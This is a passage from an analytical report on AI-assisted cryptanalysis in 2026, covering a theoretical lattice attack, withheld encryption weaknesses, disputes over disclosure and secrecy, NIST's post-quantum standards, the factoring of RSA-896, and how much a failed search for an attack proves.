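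Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified this the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which were already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also called the discovery new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery.

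Whitehouse's remarks are useful evidence because they come from a second government's technical agency, but the NCSC could have relied on its American partner's judgement instead of checking the mathematics itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that the government's announcement referred to their own discoveries. They confirmed that these discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers.

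### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the public

Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that their research teams, working separately, had recently discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that internet security relies on. These are flaws in the mathematics and not programming mistakes, so they have existed for as long as the systems have. According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

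The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and worked closely with the government since, including on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

Without dates, outsiders cannot judge how prompt the reports were. It is also unclear whether both companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third team could find them too, since two did so within a few months. If they found different ones, there may be more to find. Either way, users have reason to hurry, because secrecy may protect them only for a while.

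Both companies had expected their migration to post-quantum cryptography to take several more years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, years ahead of the federal deadlines, and earlier for critical systems. Because they know the details and the change of schedule is expensive, it is stronger evidence of concern than the wording of an announcement, although an ambitious date also supports the advice they were giving everyone else.

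Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including those used only in-house, to stop them from helping anyone devise new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such a safeguard is hard to design because defenders test a system by attacking it. CIRG wants researchers to keep examining whether Claude's technique or others could threaten the standards, and a cryptographer who asked a model to help with this would be asking for an attack on ML-KEM. The companies did not explain how a safeguard would treat such a request, or whether established researchers could get an exemption. The safeguards do not cover models from other developers.

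### Why one result was published and the other was not

Within a short time, Anthropic published a complete proof of the lattice attack but, like OpenAI, withheld even the names of the systems affected by the other weaknesses. Both decisions are defensible because the two cases differ.

| | Claude's lattice attack | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Practical danger | none at the sizes in use | no immediate threat to the public, according to the companies, but outsiders cannot measure it |
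| Replacement | few standardized alternatives, but nobody needs one yet | NIST's post-quantum standards, which take years to install everywhere |
| Value of open review | high, because experts need the method to estimate its cost and look for improvements | also high, but attackers could read the same papers |

Secrecy is more workable because a replacement exists. The government can tell people to move to the post-quantum standards without revealing what is wrong with the older systems. If someone found a practical attack on ML-KEM, this kind of warning would be much less useful, because ML-KEM is the recommended replacement.

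A warning without details doesn't tell organizations which systems to replace first, which is a problem for any that can replace only a third of them next year. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their own systems are at risk and can plan accordingly, while almost everyone else has to guess.

Outside experts could see the whole method for the lattice attack, and according to Justin Drake, the estimated number of operations fell enormously during the two weeks of review. The first estimate for the withheld weaknesses might be just as unreliable. A small group of cryptographers could examine those weaknesses privately, as CIRG's members did with the lattice drafts, but the companies did not mention any such review.

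The companies explained only part of their reasoning. Anthropic said it released the lattice papers and proofs so that others could test the work. It also stressed that the results had no practical consequences for today's security, which may be why it felt free to publish them, though it did not say so. For the withheld weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI said that finding problems early gives defenders time to act. This explains why they look for weaknesses but not why they keep the methods secret. The obvious reason for secrecy is that publication would help attackers before defenders had finished migrating. The companies did not say this directly, but their restrictions on access make little sense otherwise. They gave no reason for withholding the discovery timelines.

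### Objections to the secrecy

Christopher Soghoian, who works on privacy, cybersecurity and national security, objects to how little the public was told. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that a lack of reliable information causes panic, and that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. As he understands it, those who already know the details have promised to keep them secret.

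He also thinks NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government on this subject. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption could be useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, but only people with access to classified information can answer that.

People with relevant experience disagreed about how worried to be. Soghoian quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who thought readers were making too much of the announcements and described the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Soghoian also quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who said that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. The experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence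 that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. These views can be reconciled, because a mathematical weakness can be real and still be far from a working attack, and a migration that takes years has to begin before the attack exists.

The disagreement soon extended to the research. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography work (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The rules might require security clearances and let the agency see findings first. Reuters also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work (Constantin, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026). The NSA disputes reports that it asked them to pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

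Anthropic shared drafts of the lattice papers with outside cryptographers as well as the government before publication. If a rule had given the NSA a first look, the cryptographers might have had to wait. Soghoian thinks telling AI companies to stop cryptographic research would be unwise, and doubts it would work. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in fewer restrictions, but the argument is stronger if their teams did find the same weaknesses independently.

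### NIST's position on its standards

On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's research and still had confidence in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to accelerate their planned migration aggressively, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. It also wants to re-evaluate how long older, quantum-vulnerable systems will remain adequate and plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring them, according to Soghoian.

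Soghoian reads NIST's statement of confidence as a comment on the published lattice work alone, since NIST did not mention the private disclosures. Two days later, the companies said that the withheld weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. Their assurance deserves less trust than NIST's because it depends on findings that the public can't see, while any cryptographer can compare NIST's conclusion with the lattice papers. The companies' assurance is consistent, though, with the NSA's decision to keep recommending ML-KEM and ML-DSA for the government's own secrets.

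### CIRG's advice to users

On 30 November, CIRG had recommended that everyone continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. An organization that stopped because of the lattice attack would stay longer on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Claude's attack needs. The withheld weaknesses, which CIRG did not discuss, make delaying look even worse. Anthropic gave the same advice, though its findings had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

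CIRG's other recommendations are meant to protect against a better attack on lattices. It advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM this means raising the rank from k = 2 to k = 4, which slows both Claude's attack and the older ones. The public key grows from 800 to 1,568 bytes, which is manageable for most uses. The NSA already requires the largest versions of both standards for national security systems, as Valsorda (2026) explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*.

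Another precaution is to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Pairing ML-KEM with an older system that quantum computers can break adds a second layer of protection only until such computers arrive. A partner such as HQC, which does not use lattices, could still protect the data after that.

CIRG also wants systems that let an operator replace one scheme quickly. This takes suitable hardware as well as flexible software. The NSA tells buyers to check that equipment has enough processing power, memory and spare capacity for future algorithms, because a replacement may have larger keys or need more computation. In Britain, the NCSC responded to the American warning by stressing its existing migration timelines. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), a blog post on designing systems so that their cryptography is easy to switch, warns that cryptography is "developing more quickly than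 we are used to." Being able to replace a scheme easily is useful whichever finding turns out to be more serious, since operators don't have to guess which mathematics will fail next.

### Whether the standards should change

NIST, the NSA and CIRG all want organizations to keep adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They disagree about how much the lattice attack should change future plans.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, thinks that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are "doing fine" and that a purely theoretical result received too much attention. He finds the result reassuring because it shows that AI companies are studying both standards and that "this is the best they found."

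When he wrote this on 2 December, the argument had a gap. The companies were withholding other weaknesses they had found, so they could also have had an unpublished practical attack on the standards. Their statement of 5 December closes this gap for anyone who believes it, but how reassuring it is still depends on how hard the companies looked for such an attack, which they have not disclosed.

CIRG draws a more cautious conclusion from the same result. It expects the attack to improve and strongly recommends standardizing a wider choice of public-key systems. This does not conflict with NIST's confidence in the present standards, because a wider choice is a precaution in case those standards are broken.

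The recommendation fits less well with the NSA's approach. By Valsorda's account, CNSA 2.0 allows only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, and both are based on module lattices over the same kind of ring. A single large improvement to Claude's attack could therefore threaten both key exchange and signatures. But a short list lets suppliers concentrate on two well-studied algorithms, which matters when the NSA wants everyone to move quickly. Each additional algorithm would give them more code to write and test, and more chances to make a mistake.

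For now, the case for adding alternatives is stronger than for changing the standards. Redesigning ML-KEM would delay the migration, and the present attack gives no practical reason to do so. Work on alternatives can continue while organizations install the existing standards. An unstructured lattice scheme would avoid the symmetry that Claude exploited, but a general attack on lattices could still break it. A scheme that doesn't use lattices would protect against both kinds of attack.

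There are more non-lattice schemes for signatures than for key exchange. NIST has already selected SPHINCS+ for signatures and is considering eight more candidates, none of them based on lattices now that HAWK has been withdrawn. The only non-lattice scheme it has chosen for key exchange is HQC.

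## What the episode shows about AI as a tool for cryptanalysis

How urgently the world needs alternatives to ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends partly on how good AI is at finding attacks. In the public cases from 2026, models proved new theorems, applied recent ones to new targets and sped up known methods. Their attacks on the most trusted problems are impractical at the sizes used in real systems, and their practical attacks break short keys, weakened ciphers or little-studied systems. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding may be exceptions. A search that finds no attack is some evidence that a system is secure, but how much depends on how thorough the search was, and AI companies have published little about that.

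### What AI contributed to three results

An attack starts with an idea, and some attacks also need special software and a lot of computing power. AI's share of this work varied widely across three results from the autumn of 2026.

| Result | Idea | Software | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Claude | none, since nobody can run the attack | cost of the search undisclosed |
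| Attack on structured lattices with ordinary computers | an OpenAI model proved the underlying theorem, and ChatGPT applied it with a cryptographer's help | none, since nobody can run the attack | cost of the search undisclosed |
| Factoring of RSA-896 | mathematicians, decades earlier | Claude adapted an existing program | about 30 years of work for a single chip |

The attack with ordinary computers derives from a logic puzzle called satisfiability. A formula contains n variables, each either true or false, and the solver has to find values that make the formula true. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even with the best method, the exponent in the number of steps grows in proportion to n.

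On 26 October OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the hypothesis, and it published a manuscript and a Lean formalization (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). An Anthropic model independently reached the same result at about the same time, according to an article on the Russian science site N + 1 (Самойлова, 2026, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*).

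Cryptographers soon used the theorem. By the end of October, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum had posted an algorithm that solves the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves in less than exponential time on an ordinary computer (kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*). On 21 November the cryptographer Nigel Smart followed with an attack on structured lattices. The title page of Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, lists ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart. The paper depends on a theorem from "supplied" preprints, which suggests that Smart gave the model the papers it needed. The byline doesn't show whether Smart or ChatGPT thought of the steps from those papers to the attack.

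The improvement is slight even in theory. If the older attacks have an exponent proportional to the problem's size N, the new one has an exponent proportional to N divided by the square root of log N. With logarithms to base 2, that square root is 4 when N is 65,536, so the exponent drops from 65,536 to 16,384, ignoring constants. Even when N is 2^64, the square root is only 8. By comparison, the square of the logarithm, which governs Claude's quantum attack at a fixed rank, is 256 when N is 65,536.

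The constants rule out any practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every combination unless a formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Smart accordingly calls the lattice paper "not a claim of a practical attack" and gives no size at which the attack would overtake older methods.

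### The factoring of RSA-896

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from an old public factoring challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors and reports that Weis found them with Claude on 19 September. Anyone can confirm the factorization by multiplying the factors.

Claude's contribution was engineering. Weis used the model to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models, as Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. These GPUs would otherwise have been idle, Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Few people outside a large AI company have that many to spare.

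Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition had set the previous record on 3 September by factoring RSA-260, a number with 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). His project also used GPUs and AI agents (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Two records in 16 days, both set with AI's help, suggest that models have made it much easier to get specialized mathematical software running on modern hardware. But Weis is an experienced cryptographer, so his record doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. Nobody has measured how long the work would have taken him without Claude.

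Neither record makes it practical to break the RSA keys in use. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break." It estimates that a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the same method. At that rate, the job would take roughly a million years on a million GPUs. This is an extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands to change that conclusion. Better engineering can't speed up the method that much, so a practical attack on RSA-2048 with ordinary computers would need a new idea.

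### Flaws in less-studied systems

AI has had more practical success with systems that few people had examined. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents propose, test and refine attacks before a researcher looks at the results. Eight published constructions failed at parameters or claims that their designers had stated. In one, a lattice-based electronic voting protocol, voters under pressure can no longer hide how they voted. Another, a scheme that should commit its user to a single message, accepts any message.

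The work shows how much testing AI-generated ideas need. Almost none of the models' proposed attacks survived an exact test, and Olejnik and Naskrecki think that deciding which attacks are real takes the most effort. In their workflow, a model's output therefore never counts as evidence. Results must pass exact calculations and control experiments, and a person then decides whether they amount to a break.

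By their account, every failure "sits one level above the assumption it rests on." The designers made mistakes in what they built on a hard mathematical problem, and the problem itself may be as hard as before. Claude's quantum attack targets the hard problem directly, and a discovery there can affect every system that relies on it. This makes it the more impressive result, though the eight failures would matter more to anyone who had planned to use those systems.

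HAWK falls between these two kinds of result. Claude's attack concerned the mathematical problem behind the scheme and reduced its security at proposed sizes, but the scheme was new and nobody had deployed it. No public result from 2026 combines an AI-generated idea, a widely used system and a practical break. In October, Birch (2026) wrote in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that AI had made some progress but "not yet where it matters most." The withheld weaknesses might change that assessment because they affect cryptography in use, but outsiders don't know how close they are to working attacks.

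### What a failed attack is worth

A failed AI attack can increase trust in a system, just as failed human attacks do. The details of the attempt matter, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose cryptographers think there is a 5% chance that a feasible attack on a certain system exists, and an AI company searches for one with a method that finds an existing attack half the time. Among 1,000 such systems, about 50 would be breakable. The search would find attacks on about 25 of them and nothing on the other 975. About 25 of those 975 would still be breakable, so a failed search lowers the chance that an attack exists from 5% to about 2.6%.

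If the search instead finds an existing attack only a tenth of the time, it breaks five of the 50 breakable systems. The other 45 are among the 995 that remain, so the chance that a remaining system is breakable has fallen only from 5% to about 4.5%. In general, if p is the chance before the search that a system is breakable and d is the chance that the search would find an existing attack, the chance after a failed search is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

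In both cases the company can truthfully announce that it looked for an attack and found none. Readers need some idea of d to judge how much evidence the announcement provides.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence if the searches differ. If ten independent searches, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, all failed, the 5% would fall to about 1.8%. If all ten tried the same ideas, it would fall only to about 4.5%, however much computing power they used. Agents that are copies of one model may well try the same ideas.

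CIRG asks AI companies for the information needed to make such a judgement: their methods, the systems they failed to break and the effort they put into each. The methods would show whether a search covered new ground or repeated earlier ones. Listing the failures would prevent companies from reporting only their successes. The effort gives a rough idea of how likely the search was to succeed, although a lot of effort on a poor approach may achieve little.

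Meeting the request would also create problems for the companies, because a detailed list of failed ideas would save attackers time and reveal something about unreleased models to competitors. A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing only the targets, the amount of computation and a general description of the methods. Even that would be more than Anthropic has released about its failed searches for attacks on mainstream lattice systems.

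Effort alone can't determine d, but experiments could help estimate it. Cryptographers could give a model a system with a weakness they have found but not yet published, and see how often the model finds it. The CryptanalysisBench tasks from July already provide success rates on many broken schemes. Those rates are probably too high for a standard like ML-KEM, because experts have studied it for years and any weakness they missed must be harder to find.

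A model can also stop too early. Claude's first runs on AES found nothing, and it found its improved attack only after a researcher insisted that it keep trying. Reporting those first runs as a failed search would have made AES look slightly stronger than it was. A useful report would therefore include when and why the search ended.

Silence is weaker evidence than a reported failure. If a company would say nothing whether or not it had found an attack, its silence is no reason to change the 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI kept quiet about their other discoveries until the government's announcement, so readers can't take a lack of news from them as a good sign.

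Anthropic tested whether it could extend the lattice attack into a practical threat to widely used systems and concluded that "it could not" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Unless Anthropic has a proof that no extension can work, this means only that its attempts failed. The company is more careful about the attack itself, which it calls "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in structured lattices in the future.

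The three papers in favour of unstructured lattices avoid part of this problem because they give proofs, which readers can judge without knowing how hard Claude worked to find them. Olejnik and Naskrecki also prove the limits they report, and they list three systems that yielded no attack separately from the eight that failed. But the hardness of unstructured lattice problems is still an assumption, so failed attacks matter there too.

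### Whether attackers or defenders gain

In September, Pimpale (2026) took the pessimistic view in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI-powered mathematics might break it. The lattice result supports the first claim, because experts had studied structured lattices for years without finding Claude's algorithm, and nobody can prove that a more practical one doesn't exist.

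Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the MIT cryptographer and CIRG member, said the present attack would matter only with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Brumfiel (2026), in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, also reports that experts think it may never be usable. By this measure, attackers have gained nothing so far. However, Vaikuntanathan was describing the current algorithm, and CIRG expects improvements.

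Goldwasser thinks defenders can gain a good deal from AI, which she welcomes as a way to discover "fundamental limits" on what it takes to break a cryptosystem and as a tool for building stronger ones. She wants designers to choose key sizes that allow for further progress by AI. She also expects human experts to remain closely involved, and supports responsible disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. Above all, she distinguishes being careful about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it.

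Her argument is strongest for systems still under review. The attack on HAWK helped defenders because the designers could withdraw the scheme before anyone depended on it. An equally good attack on a widely used system would help attackers at first, since they could use it immediately while defenders spent years replacing the system. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers therefore depends a lot on how early they test a system, which is a good reason to have AI examine the next standards before anyone adopts them.

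In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, StarkWare chief executive Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) calls it "genuinely remarkable" that AI devised an attack humans had missed, but he sees no immediate threat. He argues that structured lattices contain patterns and that AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns. He therefore recommends more use of hash-based cryptography, which relies on functions that turn data into short digital fingerprints and has less of this structure. He doesn't want the world to abandon lattices overnight, and he supports systems that can switch between algorithms.

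Ben-Sasson has a stake in this conclusion, since he co-invented a proof system that uses hash functions and his company builds on it. His point about patterns is partly right, because CIRG attributes the quantum speed-up to the lattices' algebraic structure. But cryptographers knew about that structure from the start, and the hard part was finding a way to exploit it, which takes more than spotting a pattern.

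Claude also improved attacks on shortened versions of AES and LEA, which lack the kind of symmetry found in a module lattice. One of the eight failures that Olejnik and Naskrecki found was in a signature scheme's hash, where two different messages produced the same hash value. These results don't threaten the standard hash functions, but they suggest that avoiding algebraic structure doesn't guarantee protection against AI.

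Hash-based cryptography works well for signature schemes such as SPHINCS+, but nobody knows how to build practical public-key encryption from hash functions alone. Following Ben-Sasson's advice could therefore reduce reliance on ML-DSA, but replacing ML-KEM would require a different approach.

### Hype and unequal access

Some experts, including Filippo Valsorda, think the lattice result received more attention than a purely theoretical attack deserved. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticized Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks, which encouraged false reports that the company had broken today's encryption (Information Age, *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, 2026). Aaronson, who considers the result "a huge development in cryptanalysis," also didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began.

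These judgements are compatible because Valsorda was thinking of the people who run today's systems, who have no reason to change how they use ML-KEM because of the attack, while Aaronson was thinking of the underlying theory, in which researchers in quantum algorithms have a new method to study.

Unequal access to the models is a more lasting concern. Claude's lattice results came from models that outsiders cannot use, and Matthew Green had to judge the July results without access to the model that produced them. If the strongest tools stay inside a few companies, those companies decide which systems to test and who hears about the results first. The new safeguards against cryptographic attacks could make access more unequal if they also block legitimate researchers.

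Smart's paper shows that cryptographers can still do a lot with ChatGPT once someone has published the underlying theorem. A smaller episode shows that attackers can benefit from public models too. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who knew about Anthropic's paper in advance, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but Hoskinson had not mixed any random data into the hash, so anyone could check a guess at the title by hashing it. By the next morning Michael DeBono had used Gemini and Claude Fable to recover the title, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be," as Aaronson put it.

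Secrecy may not preserve one company's lead for long. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time. The two results are not fully independent, since the companies use similar methods and probably try many of the same famous problems. But an attacker with a comparable model could try those problems too.

### Why the record is hard to generalize from

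Most of the evidence about Claude comes from projects that Anthropic chose to publish. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company said it was releasing "the most impactful" of its lattice papers, so it may have kept back lesser results. The best results show what a model can do at least once, but to estimate how often it succeeds, outsiders would need to know how many targets Anthropic tried.

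Gaps in the published work are hard to interpret for the same reason. In October, Birch noticed that a list of 376 mathematics papers from OpenAI contained no cryptography. This could have meant that the models had failed at it, that nobody had asked them to try, or that the company was holding results back. OpenAI has since confirmed that it withheld some findings, but without their dates nobody can tell whether it already had them in October.

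Independent checks can establish that an attack is correct without revealing how the model found it. Anyone can multiply the factors of RSA-896 or run Lean on the lattice proofs, but neither check shows how much help Claude had, how many attempts failed first, or whether the same model would succeed again on a different problem. For that, the public depends on the accounts of people who took part. In Claude's case, most of them work for Anthropic, which now has an incentive to impress shareholders.

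CryptanalysisBench avoids some of this selection because it gives several models the same fixed set of tasks, but Anthropic helped design it. Olejnik and Naskrecki provide evidence from outside the AI companies, though mostly about less-studied constructions. A direct test of the models behind the lattice papers would require Anthropic to let outside cryptographers choose the targets and count every run, including those that find nothing.
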